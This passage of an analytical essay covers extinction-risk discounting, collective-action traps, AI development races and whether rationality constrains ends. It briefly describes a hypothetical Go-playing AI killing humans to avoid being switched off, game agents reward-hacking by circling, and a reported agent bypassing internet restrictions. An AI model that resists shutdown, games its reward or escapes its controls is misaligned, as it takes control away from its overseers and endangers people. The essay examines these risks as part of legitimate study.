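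If she cares about her descendants as much as about herself, her own death matters less, because they can enjoy what she does not live to see. In a family of constant size, births make up for deaths, so m drops out and the discount rate is M. M remains because extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner also work out the case from the standpoint of a gene, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's sense. A child carries only about half of a parent's genome, so one birth does not fully replace one death, and some discounting for m remains.

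Suppose m is 2.5% a year and people's estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1%. A selfish person's discount rate rises from about 2.6% to 3.5%, and a family head's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. For both, the present value of a benefit due in 50 years falls by about 36%. A parent who learned she was fatally ill might keep saving for her children, but if she learned that everyone was likely to die, she would have less reason to save for anyone. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction risk more seriously become less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, which increases the danger.

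They allow one exception. People who believed that a measure would reduce the risk could approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

This exception covers much of prevention. Growiec and Prettner derive the discount rates formally but discuss prevention only in words, and adding prevention to the same model changes the result. Suppose a measure removes all risk of extinction for the coming year. For the head of a family of constant size, it is worth M times the value of the whole future, which is 1/M years of present welfare. The measure is therefore worth exactly one year's welfare whether M is 0.1% or 1%. At the higher risk, the future is a tenth as long on average, but the measure is ten times as likely to save it. For a selfish person, the measure's value rises from about 4% of a year's welfare to 28%. Jones's selfish population likewise spends more on safety when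 the risk is higher.

The paradox does hold for measures that take a long time to work. If the defence would be ready only in 50 years, the family head values it 36% less when M is 1% than when M is 0.1%, because humanity may not last until then. The paradox also holds for permanent reductions in risk. Halving M for good would add 1,000 years to humanity's expected survival if M starts at 0.1%, but only 100 years if M starts at 1%. A frightened society might therefore spend heavily on emergency measures while neglecting slow research and institutions that would protect later generations.

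### If nobody came after us

In these models, the future is a stream of benefits that people value less the more distant or unlikely they are. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that we depend on later generations more intimately than this, because much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody came after us. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die.

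Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. This would probably trouble you even though you wouldn't be there to see it. You might also lose interest in many of your activities. A cancer researcher can happily work towards a cure that she will not live to see, but she would find it hard to carry on if there would be no future patients. Scheffler thinks the same might be true of people who reform institutions, write books or keep up a tradition.

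The asteroid would also kill the people you love, and that alone might explain your horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. The infertility need not shorten anyone's life, but James describes a society sinking into apathy, and Scheffler finds this plausible. In reality, everyone now alive will also die fairly soon, yet we don't treat that as an emergency. He infers that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we can go on caring about our lives while knowing that we will die, but might not be able to if we knew that humanity was about to end.

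One could object that the last generation would only be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that people would still think the situation catastrophic if robots could provide the care. This seems right, though thought experiments and a novel are weak evidence about how badly people's lives would suffer. He names some things that would still matter, including relief from pain and, probably, friendship. People might also find new purposes. A researcher who gave up looking for a cure might find looking after the dying just as worthwhile.

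If Scheffler is even roughly right, many people who have never thought about posterity already have ends that extinction would frustrate. They would not need to become more altruistic to have a reason to prevent it. In the break-even formula for an agent who minds the end of humanity separately from her own death, their L is greater than zero. Refusing to think about the danger would not protect these ends. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make us falsely believe humanity will survive. He thinks we would regard it as a poor substitute for actual survival, because the researcher, for example, wants patients to recover, and a false belief that they will would not achieve that.

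His argument also complicates the paradox of doom. People who thought extinction inevitable might sink into the apathy James describes and do nothing. But Scheffler points out that people in the infertile world would still care about humanity's survival, however many other things stopped mattering to them. As long as they thought they could prevent extinction, they would have a strong motive to try.

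The argument does not show how large L is. Scheffler would, without hesitation, choose dying sooner while humanity survives over living longer as the only person on Earth. So would most people, but the second option also involves the immediate death of everyone they love and years of solitude, so their choice is little evidence of how much they care about posterity. His cases also concern extinction that people know is coming. A three-in-a-million chance of extinction would not make a cancer researcher doubt the point of her work. She would have to weigh that chance against the benefits of taking the risk, and if L were 98, a 1% gain in utility would still justify a risk of about one in 10,000.

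Scheffler describes attitudes that he shares with many others, but he does not claim that everyone has them. He expects the prospect of doom to undermine projects aimed at personal comfort and pleasure the least. A ruler who cared only about his own comfort and pleasure could accept the whole argument as a description of other people and have no reason to change his plans.

### How far ahead the reason reaches

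In the film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, and that Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his death. He says we need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die. He is not sure we have a reason for drawing the line there, and suspects we don't know how to fit such vast stretches of time into our thinking about what matters.

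Many projects can be worthwhile even if humanity doesn't survive for very long after them. If someone found a cure for cancer in 2060 and humanity ended in 2300, the cure would still have done an enormous amount of good, and its discoverer would hardly have wasted her life.

Concern can reach further if each generation passes it on. If we want our grandchildren to have worthwhile lives, and their lives also depend on people coming after them, we have a reason to care about those later people too. But the concern may weaken at each step. If each generation cares half as much about the next generation's prospects as about its own, and a generation lasts 25 years, the result is exponential discounting at about 2.8% a year. People a century away would count a sixteenth as much as people now, and people a thousand years away about a trillionth as much.

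Ordinary ends may therefore give people a strong reason to stop a catastrophe that threatens them or their grandchildren, such as climate change or nuclear proliferation, which Scheffler mentions as things we can do something about. These ends give much less reason to refuse a technology that would bring large benefits for five centuries and then kill everyone.

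## How individually rational choices add up to catastrophe

People who all have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe may still cause one together. When many people can each do something dangerous, each may consider only the danger to herself.

Suppose ten countries can each adopt a profitable technology that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each country values the profit at 3 and its own loss in a catastrophe at 100. If the risks are additive, each adoption creates an expected loss of 1 for every country, including those that hold back. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

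| | No other country adopts | Five others adopt | All nine others adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adopts | 2 | −3 | −7 |
| It holds back | 0 | −5 | −9 |

Each country is better off by 2 if it adopts, whatever the others do. So all ten adopt, and each ends up with −7 instead of the 0 it would have had if none had adopted. Given its own values, each country would accept a risk of up to 3% for the profit. Its own project adds only 1%, but the ten projects together create a risk of 10%.

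A little concern for foreigners would solve the problem in this example. A country that adopts the technology gains 2 and causes the other nine countries a total loss of 9, so it would hold back if it gave a foreign loss more than two ninths of the weight of its own. But a more profitable technology would require more concern. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it some fraction of her annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world. If people became so altruistic that it took 2% to tempt them, the change would add protection only against technologies that save them between 1% and 2%.

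### Self-defeat without error

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory of rationality can lead everyone to a bad outcome, such as the −7 here, without being wrong. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone's aims under the theory go worse than if nobody had. The theory that each person should do what is best for herself is self-defeating in this sense. But it covers only what each person should do given what others do, and on that question its advice is correct. An adviser who persuaded one of the ten countries to hold back would have left that country worse off by 2.

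Parfit thought the same discovery was more damaging to a moral theory, because morality is supposed to tell people how to act together. In his example, each of two parents can either save her own child from a small harm or save the other's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the larger harm. Neither parent is selfish, and a government devoted entirely to its own citizens may be in the same position.

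If Parfit is right, telling the ten countries that they have miscalculated will not help. Either what they want or what they stand to gain has to change. If all ten cared equally about everyone, the table would no longer describe their choice, since each would weigh the full loss of 10 against a profit of 3. But people with the same aim can still produce a bad outcome together if they disagree about the facts.

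### The most optimistic judge

Suppose that 20 countries are each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. All of them want what is best for the world. Spraying would in fact do more harm than good, and each country has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one country sprays is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

When any one of several countries can act alone, the highest estimate of the benefit decides what happens, even if the average estimate is very accurate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can occur even if none of the countries is selfish or biased towards action. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin did so because he thought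 a few could do little harm, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

The 64% figure depends on the mistakes being independent. If all 20 countries relied on the same scientific report, they would probably be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone sprayed would be closer to 5%.

An agent who is careful enough can allow for the curse. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the act is probably worth if 19 others with evidence as good as hers have judged it harmful. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, since the winner is usually whoever most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders lower their bids to compensate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values of possible acts average zero and the typical error in an estimate is as large as the typical distance of a true value from zero. If that size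 is 1, two agents should each act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if it exceeds 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a collective action problem that affects every kind of agent. The curse is partly a failure of instrumental rationality, so better reasoning would reduce it, whereas the ten countries can't improve their position by thinking harder. But to do the calculation, an agent must know roughly how many others could act and how good their evidence is, and someone working on a secret weapon may not.

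Simpler rules also work. The agents could take a majority vote, or even let the tallest agent decide, who is no more likely than the others to be an optimist. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to this agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February.

One objection to deferring to the majority is that much progress has come from people who ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. The historical record is a good reason not to apply the rule to every leak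 or invention, but it is a weaker reason to exempt acts that could end humanity, because no one would have survived to record one that did.

The curse also affects vetoes. If 20 countries must all approve a useful safety measure, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it.

### Races

Competition pushes otherwise careful people to take risks, because anyone who slows down may lose the prize to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and notes that the model fits other technologies too.

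Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

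Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and e is 1. If the leader took every precaution, the runner-up would overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.7, because it values a chance of success more than a rival's victory. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its safety to 0.3. The runner-up could then catch up only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain. So the leader wins the race with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

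The next table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that teams' abilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

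In the model, reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own abilities, because the weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. If µ is 10 and e is 1, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's ability, including their own. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain by cutting corners. When enmity is low and ability counts for little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

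These percentages depend on invented values of µ and e. An enmity of 1 is also hard to believe if disaster means extinction, since few people would rather everyone died than see a rival company succeed. But even if enmity is so low that losing the race is only a hundredth as bad as a disaster, five teams that know each other's abilities still run a 1.2% risk of disaster when µ is 2, because the two best teams are occasionally almost level. That risk is about 4,000 times the three in a million attributed to Compton.

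### Experiments with small losses

The models assume that people pursue their own payoffs consistently, but real people may be more generous or more confused. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested how groups deal with a shared danger. They gave six players €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

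Half of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk reached the target. At 50% only one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the 90% version as its baseline, stresses how poorly the groups did even at that risk.

Some of these failures were reasonable, though. An equal share of the target was €20. At a 90% risk, players would keep €20 each if their group paid, but could expect only €4 each if it paid nothing. At a 50% risk, they could expect €20 either way. At 10%, players who paid nothing could expect €36, so even a united group that cared only about money should have accepted the risk. The 90% version is the troubling one because everyone would have gained if the group had paid, but no player could reach the target alone, and anyone who doubted the others had a reason to keep her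 money.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which players who could share their feelings and expectations did better, though genuine free riders ignored what the others shared.

Milinski's players also knew exactly how much they needed to pay. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this. Each member of a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every member 5 cents, but every member lost €15 if the group contributed too few. In one version the group needed 150 chips. In another, the threshold was equally likely to be any number between 100 and 200, and the players learned it only after they had contributed. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but cooperation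 collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect.

This is because a player whose chips complete the total saves herself €15 when the threshold is known, but when it is unknown, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to her, and the chip earns her another 5 cents. She is in the same position as one of the ten countries, since she would pay €1 to get back 20 cents while the group as a whole would gain €2.

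This version most resembles the dangers at issue here, because nobody knows how many warheads or laboratories working on dangerous viruses the world can have before disaster follows.

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would leave something for players who could never repay them. Five players shared a pool of 100 units and could each take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

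About 68% of players took their fair share of 10 or less. Even so, only four of the 18 pools whose games went on to a second group had been refilled. Two were left for the third group and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players used up the resource.

When each group instead voted and every player received the median amount, all 20 pools survived. A vote makes the outcome depend on the third most generous player instead of the greediest. If 68% of people are willing to take a fair share, five players chosen at random will all be willing only 15% of the time, but at least three of them will be willing 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people who would share only if others did, and the proportion who chose a fair share rose to 88%. Voting worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players. In longer games that Hauser and colleagues simulated from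 their data, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting.

Voting let a majority who already cared about later players overrule the rest. If most players had been selfish, the vote would have emptied the pool.

All these experiments used small sums, so we can't infer from them how often governments would risk extinction. People may take more care when their lives are at stake, or more risk because the prizes are larger too. But the experiments can show how changing the rules affects people who have the same stakes, for instance when one greedy player is enough to ruin everything or when nobody knows where the threshold lies. There is no obvious reason why these problems should disappear as the stakes rise. The experiments are probably too encouraging in one respect, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from the failure. Anna Dreber,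 a researcher who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's paper, told the news agency IPS that groups which failed could learn to do better if they played again.

### Becoming someone others can trust

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person can escape these traps without caring any more about others. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what serves her best at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she gains from it, and protects herself against everyone else. People who recognise a straightforward maximiser will leave her out of their agreements, so she misses the benefits. Gauthier reasons that if constrained maximisers do better overall, it is rational to become one and to keep one's word when the time comes.

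Much depends on how well people can recognise each other. Suppose two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, and that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves her with 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser, who then cheats her. On average they get

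constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

The constrained maximiser does better only if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is her chance of recognising another constrained maximiser, q is her chance of falling for a cheat, and r is the share of the population who are like her. If half the population is like her, p must be more than three times q, and if only a tenth is, more than eleven times.

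The standard objection to Gauthier is that a cheat benefits from looking trustworthy. This objection is serious for dangerous technology because a government can hide a weapons programme more easily than most people can hide their characters. Larger agreements also require more trust. If each of 19 partners is independently 95% likely to keep a promise, the chance that all of them will keep it is 38%.

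Parfit also argued that it may be rational to acquire a disposition that later makes one act irrationally. If a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe, you might do well to take a drug that makes you too crazy to respond to threats, though what you do under the drug would still be crazy. Similarly, a leader may deter a nuclear attack by becoming someone who would retaliate, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliation would kill millions for nothing. Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out such a threat could be rational, though he later revised this view. A disposition to keep promises is far more attractive than one to retaliate, but deterrence shows that acting on a disposition can be disastrous even when having it is beneficial.

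### Pledges to pause

AI companies have faced a version of this problem. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

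The new rule resembles the race model, in which a leader that knows its rivals' abilities can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic could reasonably argue that if it paused alone, companies that might be less careful would take the lead, but every other company can make the same argument.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way for AI companies to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others and that OpenAI promised to match it. Gauthier's argument requires that companies can find out who is keeping an agreement, and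 evaluators could help them do so. But the race model suggests that evaluators could make matters worse if they also let rivals learn how close the race is.

OpenAI has since paused on its own. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) describes a halt to training and to other work that lets the company's most capable models use tools. The simplest version of the race model would not predict this. But an AI that escapes its developer's controls also endangers the developer, and a company has more reason to stop when it would bear more of the harm.

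As of early October 2026, the companies had no binding agreement to slow down. On 29 September six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, September 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

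### Enforcement

A penalty can change the payoffs. In the example of the ten countries, a fine of more than 2 would make every country hold back. Each country would welcome a fine that applied to all ten, because the country would end up with 0 instead of −7. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to be more than 20. Countries with different values might agree to such a system, but somebody would still have to do the inspections and collect the fines.

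Bostrom thinks some technologies could require far more drastic enforcement. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million had used one, many cities would have been destroyed. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

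Other vulnerabilities could lead even sane people to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines that the Trinity test had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The Americans would have badly wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler wouldn't. More careful scientists could not have solved that problem, because there was no way to make both sides wait.

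Bostrom considers two general remedies. He describes a system for stopping dangerous individuals, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and software monitors the feeds for suspicious behaviour. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income. He proposes global governance to restrain reckless states, strong enough to make them cooperate even when their security is at stake. Each remedy covers only part of the danger, since a government that watched its citizens perfectly could still join an arms race.

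Bostrom acknowledges that he barely discusses the disadvantages of these remedies. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Mass surveillance would also make it much easier for a dictator to stay in power, and it might drive some people to the kind of hatred it was supposed to guard against.

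The most complete form of global governance would be a single world power that nobody could resist. It would end arms races and greatly weaken the unilateralist's curse. If one government could spray the atmosphere instead of 20, the chance that someone does so by mistake would fall from 64% to 5%. But even if the world power's rulers cared only about themselves, no independent government would be left to object to their mistakes or try something different.

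A permanent world tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would lose its future. Suppose a power that controlled the world would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 4% but bring an 8% chance of permanent tyranny. Creating it would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than about three quarters as bad as extinction. Nobody knows the real figures, and people disagree about how the two outcomes compare. Trying to create such a power is also dangerous, since a country that seemed close to controlling the world would give its rivals a reason to attack while they still could.

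Governments can begin with narrower measures. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone else, instead of every laboratory having its own machine. This would protect against only some engineered diseases and do nothing about nuclear war, but governments could abandon it if it worked badly.

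## Whether reason can rule out catastrophic ends

Fines and inspections work on people who have something to lose, but they can't deter someone who wants everyone to die, himself included. If a fuller account of rationality showed that nobody could reason well and still want humanity to end or be indifferent to it, good reasoning would offer some protection.

### People who have wanted it

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a button that ended the human species. Such a person would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, meaning that he wants every other human to die. Most violent people are neither. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

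Torres found no notable group that wanted everyone to die, itself included, though some religious groups have wanted either their own deaths or the deaths of others. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves because they expected to board a spacecraft that was following a comet. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people, in the hope of starting an apocalyptic war that its own members would survive.

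A few individuals may have come closer. James Lee, who took hostages at a Discovery Channel building in 2010, called children "future catastrophic pollution" and wanted people to stop having them. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, but this is a guess, and Lee is dead, so he cannot be asked. Others want something short of extinction, and *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists three such aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, and setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war.

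The two cults had false beliefs about what would happen next, and accepting the truth would have removed their reasons for acting. Lee also chose his means badly, since threatening a television company cannot end human reproduction, but he would have been more dangerous if he had reasoned better about means. A woman might want humanity to end because she sees no other way to end suffering, and she might know exactly how to bring that about. She would be making no mistake about means, so any mistake she made would have to be about her ends.

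### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the best-known statement of the view that skill and ends are independent, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

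Hume's view that reason can't condemn a preference would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can move people to act without desire, an intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have desires strong enough to override them.

The orthogonality thesis is one of two premises in a common argument that AI threatens humanity. The other is that AI far more capable than people is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They argue that an AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do, but that the thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence.

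In one thought experiment, a superhuman player of the board game Go realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. If it can realise this, the argument goes, it should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning, just as an adult playing chess with a small child can decide to let the child win. On this view, a machine that can think far enough beyond the game to threaten humanity should be able to reflect on its goal and revise it.

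Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider any thought that a person can, but need not accept it. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Another such thought is that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal. If "better" means better for winning at Go, this is false. If "better" means something else, such as fewer breaches of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree without caring about it.

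Reflection would not usually lead it to change its goal either, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives an everyday example in a short summary of his work on the question. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason to keep that desire, because without it they might join the other side.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges this step, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right about goals that lapse. But an agent that deliberately changes its goal decides to do so while it still has the old one, and the change will usually have low expected utility by the preferences it has then. In any case, an agent whose goals can lapse might drift towards catastrophic ends as easily as away from them.

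Existing machines also provide some evidence. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points to programs that learn to play video games by collecting rewards. Some have become very good at collecting them by going round in circles, which was not what their designers wanted. He leaves open whether a system could acquire the much wider abilities of a superintelligence while pursuing such a pointless goal.

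Müller and Cannon are right that people often mean more by intelligence than skill with means. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word for this skill. But whatever we call it, an agent with enough of it and the wrong ends could cause a catastrophe. Showing that such an agent would still be irrational requires an argument that reason itself limits which ends an agent can have.

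### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers an argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She follows Kant in using "humanity" for the capacity to act for reasons and choose one's own ends. In outline, she argues as follows:

1. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs a reason to act.
2. Her reasons come from descriptions under which she values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen.
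3. She needs some such description only because she is a creature that acts for reasons.
4. So if she treats any of her reasons as genuine, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, in the sense that one person's reasons also have force for others.
6. So she must value everyone's humanity.

If Korsgaard is right, a man who sets out to kill everyone is trying to destroy something that he is committed to valuing.

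The claim that reasons are public is probably the weakest. A chess player understands that her opponent has a reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help him. A killer might likewise admit that his victims' humanity matters to them but deny that it has to matter to him. Korsgaard compares reasons to the meanings of words, which can't be private to one speaker. She imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can't hear his words as mere noise, and she thinks you already acknowledge a reason to stop in understanding them. The question would move most of us, but the killer can understand it as well as the chess player understands her opponent's plans and still not share the stranger's reason.

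Even if the argument succeeds, it does not cover every way the species could go extinct. By "humanity," Korsgaard means something each person has, not the survival of the species. Her argument clearly counts against killing everyone, but much less clearly against a generation freely choosing to have no children.

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose nobody counts as an agent unless she values humanity. The killer can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who resembles an agent in other ways but lacks this commitment. Similarly, someone who arranges chess pieces in a pretty pattern isn't playing chess, so the rules of chess give her no reason to try for checkmate.

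Korsgaard's defenders answer that we can't decline to be agents the way we can decline to play chess, since even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which is what agents do. Enoch later replied that being unable to leave an activity does not give us a reason to do it well. Whoever is right, someone with a working bomb is equally dangerous whether or not they count as an agent in Korsgaard's sense.

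### Smith on convergence

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith starts from the desires people would have if they were fully rational. Applied to catastrophe, the argument of his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) would run like this:

1. What a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
2. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has desires that form a coherent and unified whole.
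3. All fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
4. They would want nobody to destroy humanity.
5. So nobody has a reason to destroy it, and anyone who wants to is not fully rational.

Smith discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has a reason to get rich no matter how much it harms others. Smith accuses the criminal of arrogance for sticking to this opinion when almost everyone disagrees. But the criminal's critics are not fully rational either, so their agreement is only weak evidence of what fully rational people would want.

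The third step is the most doubtful. Suppose a woman wants her neighbour to recover, a stray dog to be fed and a prisoner to go free. She can unify these desires by wanting less suffering in general. A man who loves a forest, a river and a colony of seabirds, and cares little for people, can unify his by wanting nature to be left undisturbed. As he learns more about what people do to forests, he may increasingly wish that people were gone. Both have become more coherent, but each has moved towards the general principle closest to their original desires.

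Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could settle almost anywhere. On the strongest form of the opposite view, it could settle at only one point. The number of possible endpoints could also lie between these extremes. To rule out catastrophe, it would be enough for humanity to survive at every endpoint, even if rational people still disagreed about a great deal. Nobody has shown that even this weaker kind of convergence would occur.

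Dung mentions some historical evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jews whom the regime had driven out, and they did not need unusual intelligence to see what was wrong with it.

Smith accepted that convergence might fail, in which case there would be no reasons of the kind he describes. In later work he tried to derive convergence from the idea of an ideal agent, who he thinks must want to help others exercise their rational capacities and not to interfere with them. This makes convergence easier to explain, but it raises Enoch's question of why anyone should care about being such an agent.

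### Parfit on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit does not try to derive good ends from agency or coherence. He appeals directly to cases such as the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. One can set out the argument like this:

1. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day.
2. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one who feels it.
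3. What gives anyone a reason to avoid agony is how it feels, and the day of the week does not affect that.
4. It is irrational for a preference to depend on something that gives no reason either way.
5. So his preference is irrational, although he has made no mistake about facts or means.

Parfit also described an altruist who cares greatly about anyone within a mile of him and very little about anyone further away. If preferences like these are irrational, rationality involves more than choosing good means.

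The American philosopher Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks a person's reasons ultimately depend on what that person values, so someone who was fully coherent could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without making a mistake. She suggests that we find him absurd because we picture a human being who dreads pain as we do and has overlooked something. If we filled in the details of a life in which this attitude was coherent, he would seem more like a visitor from another planet.

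Street takes the same view of a fully coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He would have a reason to torture people. The rest of us would not have to put up with it, since our own values would give us excellent reasons to stop him.

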